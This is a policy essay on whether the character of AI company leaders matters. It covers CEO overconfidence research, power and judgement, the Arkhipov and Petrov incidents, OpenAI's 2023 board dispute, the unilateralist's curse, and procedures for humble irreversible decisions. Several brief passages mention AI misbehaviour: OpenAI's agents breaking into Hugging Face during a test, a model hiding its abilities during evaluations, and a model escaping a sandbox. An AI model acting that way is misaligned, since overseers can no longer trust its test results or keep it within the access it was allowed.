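Overconfidence has advantages too. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh found that companies with overconfident CEOs got more patents, both in total and per dollar spent on research, though only in innovative industries. A board that wants to build frontier AI may therefore have good commercial reasons to hire someone who is bad at judging when to stop.

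In *It's All about Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) studied narcissism among 111 heads of computer companies. Few executives would fill in a personality test, so the researchers used indirect signs, such as the size of an executive's photograph in the annual report and how often he or she said "I" in interviews. The more narcissistic executives made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies' results swung more widely but were no better or worse on average. Shareholders can offset one leader's failure with another's success by owning many companies, but a success at one AI developer cannot make up for a catastrophe at another.

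The evidence on humble leaders is weaker. Ou, Waldman and Peterson surveyed 105 small and medium-sized American computer companies for *Do Humble CEOs Matter?* (2018). They treated humility as seeing oneself accurately, appreciating other people's strengths and being willing to learn. Senior managers under a humble chief executive shared more information and made more decisions together, and companies with such teams tended to perform better. The study did not directly show that humility caused the better performance. The link was indirect, involving several other factors, and people may describe their boss more kindly when the company is doing well.

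*The Case for Humble Expectations* (Petrenko et al., 2019) gives another reason for caution. It found that companies with humble leaders did better on the stock market partly because analysts expected less of them. This benefits shareholders, but it isn't evidence that humble leaders make better decisions.

Most of this research also has a problem of cause and effect, because boards may choose a bold leader when they already want a bold strategy. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found no unusually large changes in company policy after chief executives left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. The direct effect of a chief executive's personality may therefore be smaller than the other studies suggest. None of these studies examined whether a leader halted a dangerous project. But the finding about sharing information seems the most relevant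 to AI, because a developer has to hear about a problem before it can stop a project.

### What power does to judgement

Even a good judge of character has to allow for how power can affect a decision-maker's judgement. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies. People who had more power, or whom the researchers had led to feel powerful, trusted their own first judgement more, took less advice and made less accurate estimates.

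Later work has undermined other famous results in this field. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap had 42 people hold either expansive or cramped poses for two minutes, and reported that the two groups then differed in hormone levels and appetite for risk. Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015. Those in expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and choices did not change, and Carney later said she no longer believed in the effect. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, and people have long cited this as proof that power corrupts. But Le Texier (2019) found in the experiment's archives that the experimenters had told the guards how to behave.

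In a more convincing study, *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) had participants divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by leaving less for the group in total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 people, leaders who had scored high on honesty took less at first, but this trait did not protect them from the effect of power.

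The sums were small and the power lasted only a session or two, so the experiment does not show how a founder will behave after ten years. But it tested the effect of discretion directly, and people with more discretion behaved worse as a result. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company would need to keep checking on its chief executive even if it had chosen an honest one.

### Arkhipov and Petrov

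Two Soviet officers have become the standard examples of character preventing a disaster.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small practice charges to force the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to the surface. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. He then talked to the political officer and to Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

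On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

| | B-59, 1962 | Early-warning centre, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| What several sources support | The Americans dropped charges, and the submarine surfaced without firing its nuclear torpedo | The system raised a false alarm, and Petrov reported it as false, as a senior general later confirmed |
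| What rests mainly on one person | Orlov's account of the order and the conversation that followed it | Petrov's account of his reasoning and his doubts |
| What remains in dispute | Whether Savitsky ever meant to fire, which the captain of another submarine doubted | Whether a different report would have led to war, since Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar evidence |

Even Orlov's version, in which Arkhipov was one of two officers who talked to the captain, does not support the popular story that he alone saved the world. There is clearer evidence of his courage from the year before, when he served through a reactor accident on another submarine.

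Petrov's reasons for judging the warning false mostly concern competence. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. But he was, by his own account, far from certain, so he also needed the nerve to contradict the system. Someone with the same knowledge but less nerve might have passed the warning on.

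Ordinary procedures have also stopped false alarms. In November 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the raw data from radars and satellites, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert. Few people know their names, and a history of famous individuals leaves out most of the cases in which a second source of evidence exposed a false alarm.

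One person of good character can block an action that needs everyone's agreement, but not an action that any competitor can take alone. If three officers must all agree to fire, as popular accounts say was the rule on the Soviet submarine B-59, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 66%. If five developers can each release a dangerous model without anyone's consent, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%, even though each developer has a 90% chance of holding back, compared with 30% for each officer.

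### Sam Altman and OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 because the directors did not trust him. Much of the detail came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the former director Helen Toner described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because, he said, he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

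Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, answered "Not always" when asked whether she had thought Altman honest by autumn 2023, according to Seetharaman, who covered the trial for Reuters. But Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always been honest in their direct dealings, and Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said Altman had been open about his financial conflicts of interest. Altman said he considered himself honest and trustworthy. The jury rejected Musk's case because he had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle whether Altman was honest.

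The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for a committee of OpenAI's new board, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

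Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, responded in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reports. The public cannot easily judge between them and the new board because OpenAI released only a summary of the review.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, under a title that raised the question of whether he could be trusted. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the profile's main evidence was memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. The reporters called these memos an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations. They also spoke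 to more than 100 people, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

After an attacker threw a petrol bomb at his house, Altman wrote a blog post calling the profile "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. In the post, he admitted that he had handled himself badly in the conflict with OpenAI's old board and that his dislike of conflict had caused "great pain" at the company. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as calling himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". He apologised to people he had hurt, but did not concede that he had lied.

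The allegations carry some weight because they come from several people who worked closely with Altman, and because some of the memos date from before the lawsuit and the dismissal. But Musk, Amodei and Sutskever now run competing AI companies, and most of OpenAI's employees signed the letter asking for Altman's return. WilmerHale's finding on safety also limits what the case can show. The directors acted on doubts about Altman's honesty, and there is no public proof that these doubts concerned a particular dangerous decision. Still, part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, so they cannot supervise safety if they cannot rely on what he tells them.

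The conduct of OpenAI's directors mattered as much as Altman's. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but he was reinstated within a week, after much of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's main investor, backed him in public. More patient directors might have gathered their evidence before dismissing him, and then explained it.

In principle, Altman doesn't ask anyone to rely on his character. He testified that OpenAI's founders did not want advanced AI under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". A company that depends on one person's virtue also has no good answer to who should control it after that person dies. By Altman's account, when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children.

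### A president as the only guardrail

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States has one. In *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, Scribner (2026) counts this as Trump's third attack in three days on calls for AI safety rules.

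Trump said that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. He is right that these powers exist, and in an emergency a president would have to make quick decisions whatever laws Congress had passed.

But strength and intelligence are not the character traits on which the argument from discretion depends, because a strong and clever president could still hide bad news or use the powers against a personal enemy. Trump gave the example that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge such a claim from the June order against Anthropic's models, because the order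 came without an explanation.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the AI Futures Project wants restraint to last until 2040, a period that includes the elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. If voters had an 80% chance of choosing someone fit to be the only guardrail at each election, they would have a 51% chance of doing so all three times. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* contrasts his view with those of Barack Obama and Kamala Harris, who want laws and, in Harris's case, a federal oversight body that would outlast any president.

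### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), the post had more than 150 million views within days.

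He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he says he therefore has nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up the money is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about what would happen later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he did not call the safety work fake. He described researchers who see the danger clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. His account is partly evidence against the importance of character, because he blames the race more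 than the people in it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put its probability at more than 10% within a decade. He stayed at Anthropic, which he thinks is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both men appear honest and hold similar views of the risk, so honesty alone does not determine what a person does about it.

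Coxon also claimed that many executives soften their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the accusation, which outsiders cannot check. If he is right, politicians are getting a milder warning than executives give each other, and those executives are not being candid, even if none of them lies.

Resigning got Coxon an audience he would not have had as an employee, but it also took a worried researcher out of the company. If the people most troubled by a project keep leaving, those who remain will be more comfortable with it and less likely to resist later decisions.

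### Whether situations matter more than traits

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that character explains much behaviour. This view, called situationism, draws on experiments such as *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. Each student passed a man slumped in a doorway on the way. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. The students' religious attitudes did not predict who stopped. The philosopher John Doris argues in *Lack of Character* (2002) that such results make it unlikely that people have broad traits, such as honesty or compassion, that show up in every setting.

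Competing developers are always in a hurry, like the students who were late. If hurry can have this effect on people training for the ministry, slowing the race between developers might do more for safety than replacing their leaders.

The psychologists Funder and Ozer (1983) showed that the contrast is less sharp than it looks. They converted the effects of situations in several classic experiments, including this one, into correlations of around 0.4. Traits often predict single actions with correlations of up to about 0.3, so situations have an advantage, but not an overwhelming one.

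Traits also predict a person's average behaviour much better than they predict any single act. Suppose how honestly people behave on one occasion correlates at only 0.2 with how honestly they behave on another. Their average over 25 occasions would then correlate at about 0.86 with their average over the next 25, but at only about 0.42 with their behaviour on the next occasion alone. A long record is therefore a good guide to how a chief executive will usually treat the board, but a much poorer guide to one decision about whether to release a dangerous model. Character matters more for the hundreds of small choices that determine whether bad news reaches senior leaders than for one dramatic choice at the end.

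### Choosing the right people

Even if character matters, outsiders may be unable to judge it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of almost 25,000 people, who correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most were judging strangers from brief statements. Colleagues with years of contact should do better, although such colleagues gave opposite accounts of Altman under oath. Voters and foreign governments know the heads of AI companies mainly through interviews and blog posts, which those heads have good reason to prepare carefully.

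Competition also affects who reaches the top. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva et al., 2015) combined many earlier studies and found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders but were no more effective in the role. In the Armstrong model of a race, the less careful of two equally skilled teams always wins. That isn't always true in real competition, but investors fund founders who promise to move fast, and a researcher who thinks nobody should build superintelligence is unlikely to start a company to build it. The people with the most discretion over frontier AI are therefore probably selected more for ambition than for restraint.

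A reputation for good character can do harm if it becomes an excuse for weak rules. A company's request to be trusted is most persuasive when it really has been careful. Anthropic had the best reputation for caution among the large developers when it dropped its promise to pause. A careful founder can also change their mind, or sell the company or retire and leave the weak rules to a successor.

These objections are good reasons not to substitute character for rules, but they don't show that rules can work without it. When the automatic stop failed during OpenAI's training run on 20 September, staff had to end the run by hand. Apollo Research may tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, but someone at Apollo has to be willing to annoy a client that controls its access. A whistleblower law protects an employee who has already decided to take a risk. These decisions all fall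 to people well below the chief executive, so the argument from discretion is too narrow if it considers only the people at the top.

Good rules reduce the courage each of these people needs. OpenAI's default of pausing after an unresolved alarm does this for its staff. A director can more easily question a chief executive if the board has its own source of information.

Outsiders can also check whether a leader accepts limits that he or she cannot remove, which is easier to observe than virtue. For example, a chief executive could show self-restraint by giving an outside body the power to halt a training run and publishing the contract. A company can also require humility in irreversible decisions, so that caution depends less on who is in charge.

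## Humility as a rule for irreversible decisions

Humility in a decision means giving proper weight to one's own chance of error and to other people's judgement. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) describes it as an attitude of uncertainty, openness to evidence and respect for dissenting opinions. His example is a professor who knows far more about Kant than any undergraduate, yet allows that a student may be right about a point of interpretation. The professor can be humble without underrating his own ability. Humility also differs from modesty, which concerns how people talk about themselves. A founder who jokes about his failings but ignores a bad test result is modest without being humble. Humble people can also be decisive. A surgeon, for example, can ask for a second opinion and operate the same day.

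Humility is most valuable before steps that nobody can undo. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### How one optimist can decide for everyone

In the earlier example, any of five developers could release a dangerous model alone. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. With 20 developers, the chance is 88%.

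In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, it arises even when everyone wants what is best for all and people overestimate the value of a step as often as they underestimate it, because the most optimistic person decides what happens. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

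Requiring several developers to agree makes a harmful release much less likely, but it can also block a good one. The table assumes that each developer recognises a good step 90% of the time.

| Developers who must agree | A harmful step happens | A good step happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Two | 8.1% | Over 99.9% |
| Three | 0.9% | 99% |
| Four | 0.05% | 92% |
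| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority rule works well for most decisions. If good and harmful steps are equally common, requiring a fourth developer to agree is worthwhile only if the damage from a harmful step is more than 9 times the benefit of a good one. Requiring a fifth is worthwhile only if the damage is more than 729 times the benefit. Unanimity is therefore far too strict for an ordinary product, but it could make sense for a step that might kill everyone.

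If developers must agree unanimously, each of them has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person then decides. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures in the table depend on developers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time all five rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, which is still wrong 10% of the time. A harmful step then happens 25% of the time if any developer can act alone, down from 41%. But under majority rule the risk rises from 0.9% to 5.4%. Even requiring unanimity only lowers it to 5.0%, and adding more developers who rely on the same evidence barely helps.

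*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, cites work which found that majority voting can tolerate some correlation between voters. AI developers' judgements are probably highly correlated, because they train models in similar ways, hire from the same small group of researchers and use many of the same tests. A model that hid its abilities during one company's tests might well do so at the others.

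Commercial pressure can also push everyone's judgement in the same direction. If it raised each developer's chance of wrongly approving a harmful step from 10% to 30%, a majority would approve it 16% of the time, even if the errors were otherwise independent. A vote among developers therefore protects the public less than the simple example suggests. The vote would be safer if it included people with different evidence and nothing to gain from the release.

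### What a lone optimist should conclude

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Sharing information is the obvious first step, but people often still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

A developer can also consider what the others' restraint implies. If one of the five developers thinks a step is safe and the other four have independently judged it harmful, the optimist's chance of being right is only about 1 in 730, assuming again that good and harmful steps are equally common. The optimist can see this without new data about the model if it accepts that the others are as competent as it is.

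*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to people who can't talk to each other. Its example is a group of researchers who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. If they all stay silent because they expect the others to have doubts, their silence is no longer evidence of doubt, and each has a reason to publish. The solution is for each researcher who likes the paper to publish it only some of the time, or about 15% of the time if there are 15 researchers who are each right 75% of the time. A harmful paper would then still appear 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all the researchers followed their own impressions and 1.7% if they held a majority vote.

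People can also defer in what they do without changing their minds. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help somewhat. In the five-developer example, if only the tallest person could decide, a harmful step would happen 10% of the time, because the group would have one chance to make a mistake instead of five. Existing law or a majority vote would be easier to accept than a rule based on height. A company that follows such a rule can still believe, and say publicly, that its model is safe.

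Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the race model *Racing to the Precipice*, thinks the unilateralist's curse is real but that society already controls it in many fields (*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016). He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. He thinks the researcher should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. In his view, individuals need to worry about the curse when a disaster is rare but extreme, regulation is weak, or a technology is new. He expected all three to be true of future AI. The voluntary testing and late incident reports of 2026 suggest that he was right about regulation.

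### The case against maximising

People can also do harm by pursuing a good aim too hard. The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped start the effective altruism movement, made this argument in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. The movement encourages people to use evidence to do more good with their money and careers. Ord was responding to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to give it away. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud later that year.

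Ord imagines a choice between saving 1, 99 or 100 lives. A strict maximiser insists on 100, but almost all the benefit comes from not choosing 1. In real life the last bit of improvement is often the most damaging, because people use up the easy options first. A hospital can usually shorten its waiting times a little by organising itself better, but if shorter waits are its only goal, it will eventually rush patients through and treat them badly. Similarly, a runner might give up friends and a career for a slightly faster time.

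The damage would be acceptable if the target included everything that matters. Ord doubts that anyone can be sure of this, since nobody knows which moral theory is right. He adds that the last few options may also be very risky, and that people who ignore everyone else's aims are hard to work with. An AI company that believes its lead will make the future safe could easily make this mistake by giving up testing time and honesty with regulators to extend that lead by a few weeks.

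Ord's argument fits safety targets less well. The difference between 99% and 100% is small when the goal is money or speed, but one remaining hole in a sandbox can be enough for a model to escape. Even then, an engineer who thinks only about that hole may neglect the rest of the system.

Schwitzgebel makes a related objection to standard decision theories, which tell people to bring about whatever outcome they calculate to be best. He says these theories implicitly make everyone "a decider for the world". Under such a theory, a single dissenter who can bring about an outcome alone should do so, even if 99% of people think it is bad. He is writing about how to design superintelligent AI, which he thinks should take a small step, wait to see how others react, and then reassess. His reasoning applies just as well to the people who build AI.

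A defender of decision theory could answer that the dissenter has calculated badly, because the disagreement of the other 99% is evidence too. Ord similarly defends utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much happiness as possible. He argues that it is a standard for judging actions but often a poor method for choosing them, because people who calculate the consequences of every act tend to favour themselves. This defence seems right in theory, but it supports Schwitzgebel's practical advice. If people are bad at these calculations, they need rules that limit how far they act on the results.

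### Why integrity matters more as power grows

In the same interview, Ord offers a simple model of integrity, in which a person's impact is the scale of their work multiplied by their character. Scale can vary thousands of times over, while character varies much less, mostly between −1 and +1. But because character can be negative, it can turn a benefit into a harm. If a founder's work has a scale of 1,000, a character score of 0.4 gives a result of 400, and a score of −0.2 gives −200. At a scale of 1, a founder with a score of −0.2 does only 0.2 units of harm.

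These numbers are illustrative, and a single score leaves out how much people's behaviour changes with their situation. But the model explains why a trait that seems minor in a junior employee can be dangerous in a chief executive. It suggests that checks on people should grow with their power, yet companies often give successful founders more freedom. Ord also thinks people should apply a stricter standard than "innocent until proven guilty" when deciding whether to join or promote someone's organisation.

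In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warned that people feel entitled to do whatever it takes when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act. That fairly describes how some AI companies justify racing.

### Whether a civilisation can be humble

*We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure* (Ord, 2020) compares humanity to an adolescent who takes risks with the rest of their life while thinking only a few hours ahead. A typical species lasts about a million years and humans have existed for about 200,000, so on the scale of one human life, humanity is an adolescent and a four-year election cycle lasts about four hours. Ord applies the idea of character to humanity as a whole, calling traits such as prudence and patience "civilisational virtues", and thinks humanity needs more of both.

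Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that a civilisation can in principle have virtues even though it has no single mind, because a group can have traits that its members lack. Individual scientists are often biased and attached to their own theories, but science as a whole has methods that slowly weed out mistakes. By the same reasoning, a civilisation would be intellectually humble if its institutions recognised that it could be wrong and kept it from acting overconfidently.

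On some accounts of group virtue that Sandberg discusses, a market that makes people richer isn't virtuous, because its participants aren't jointly aiming at that result. For a civilisation to have virtues, its members must be able to reflect together and act on their conclusions. Sandberg questions whether humanity can do this now, because independent states control so much of what happens, though he counts the Montreal Protocol as a partial success.

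The philosophical question may never have a clear answer, but policy doesn't depend on one. Sandberg's comparison with science is useful either way because it suggests that a group can become humbler by changing its procedures, even if its members stay just as proud.

### Procedures that build in humility

People who have invested in a project tend to find reasons to continue. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw found that business students gave more money to a failing division of a company if they had chosen that division themselves. A developer can reduce this temptation by deciding, before it runs the tests, what result would stop a release.

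Some of the best evidence for setting criteria in advance comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only 2 did. Other practices also changed during those years, but the drop is so large that losing the freedom to choose a measure afterwards probably explains part of it. Capability thresholds for AI also set criteria in advance, but they offer little protection if a company can rewrite them after a bad result.

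Before an irreversible step, someone who actually disagrees with it should have to find and present the best case against it. In experiments published in 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members truly disagreed searched for evidence in a more balanced way. Appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view as an assignment, helped less. A company would therefore do better to ask employees who already oppose a release than to give a supporter the job. The experiments studied how groups search for information, so they don't prove that real dissent would make decisions about AI safer.

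A two-key rule means that no single person can take an irreversible step alone. In the five-developer example, requiring one more developer to agree cuts the risk from 41% to 8.1%. Real checks often work less well because people rely on each other. In August 2007 an American bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after several crews had each failed to check the missiles properly, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Hospitals often have two nurses check a drug before giving it, but when Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2020, they found too little evidence that this reduced errors. The second person needs to examine the evidence separately, before hearing the first person's answer.

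**Reversible trials.** A developer can give a model to a few users, wait, and expand access only if nothing goes wrong. A 2006 drug trial in London shows why waiting matters. Doctors gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart, and all six soon had failing organs. If the doctors had waited several hours after the first dose, they would probably have spared the other five. Experts who investigated the trial recommended longer gaps between volunteers.

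A gradual AI release protects people only if the harm shows up early and the developer can still withdraw the model. It would not catch a weakness that criminals discover after a year. The trial itself can also be dangerous, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

**Outside review.** Armstrong describes how scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous as part of their research defended the work by citing internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Such reviews may be good enough for ordinary research, but nobody designed them for a small chance of a global disaster.

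There is strong evidence that reviewers' independence matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model, but AI auditors face the same conflict of interest when developers choose and pay them.

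The case for outside review is the strongest of the five because it rests on a field experiment that changed what companies did. Two-key rules have the weakest direct support, but they are cheap and would probably work better with independent checks.

### Humility about forecasts of disaster

Critics can fairly point out that people who predict catastrophe should be humble too. Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but he doesn't share the near certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential) from all causes this century at about one in six. He admits that nobody can state such risks precisely, because nobody can run the experiment a thousand times.

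Uncertainty doesn't remove the risk. Someone who gives equal weight to an expert who says 10% and another who says 0.1% should act on a risk of about 5%, which is half the pessimist's figure but about 50 times the optimist's. Because one high estimate can dominate an average, anyone can abuse the method by announcing an alarming number. A humble decision-maker therefore has to check the evidence behind each forecast before giving it any weight.

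Humility isn't always a reason to wait. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't, and the chance of harm is 10%. Releasing the model now has an expected value of −1. Testing it first raises that to 6 if the test catches 80% of harmful models and the delay does harm of 1. If the chance of harm is only 0.1%, releasing at once is worth 9.89 and testing first is worth 8.97, so it's better not to wait. A test that can't detect the problem is worthless whatever the risk. Developers should therefore have to say what they expect to learn from a delay.

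### The people whom delay harms

Caution also harms people, but they are harder to identify than the people harmed by a reckless release. In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues combined the results of 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. They found that by 1973 the evidence already showed that the drug saved lives. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with about 34,500 patients, many of whom didn't get the drug. Each trial may have looked prudent, but together they delayed the use of a treatment that worked.

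Safe and powerful AI might save far more people, so a long delay could do great harm. Waiting a year is still better by Carlsmith's estimate, which includes this harm, but only if the wait lowers the risk from misaligned AI by enough. A fair procedure would require people who want to delay a release to estimate the harm of waiting, just as developers should have to estimate the danger of the release.

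*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, raises the broader objection that history doesn't clearly support conformity. It cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak.

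They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that in Ellsberg's case a vote that included the public might have favoured the leak. Their 2013 version adds that past innovations may have amounted to one big bet on science, which succeeded but need not always do so. The most important difference for AI is that society survived most of the mavericks' mistakes and could correct them. The principle should therefore apply to irreversible steps and leave people free to publish criticism or report a danger. Requiring employees to get most of their colleagues to agree before warning the public would weaken containment.

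Another reason for caution about conformity, according to the 2013 paper, is that it makes powerful groups more powerful. In the paper's example, the public is better off if the mafia bosses in a cartel find it hard to cooperate. Developers who agree on when to release models could also agree to keep prices high, so the people who hold the keys should include some who don't work for the developers.

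### When the reckless do not wait

Humble people who hold back may leave the decision to reckless ones. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will spray whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the four might exclude the fifth from the vote, because it would influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom.

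The restraint of the other four would still do some good. In the five-developer example, suppose four developers act only if three of them agree, and the fifth acts alone. A harmful step then happens about 10% of the time, compared with 41% if all five act alone. But the developer that refuses to cooperate is probably also the least careful. If it has a 50% chance of judging a harmful step safe, the step happens about 50% of the time, even though the four careful developers have given up most of their influence. If nobody cooperated, it would happen about 67% of the time.

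A cautious developer doesn't have to respond to reckless rivals by becoming reckless too. It can doubt its own judgement about a model and still insist that every company follow the same release rule, or ask a government to impose one. It can also make its restraint conditional on evidence that its rivals are holding back, as in an assurance game. Waiting unconditionally makes more sense when going ahead would add a lot of danger whatever its rivals do.
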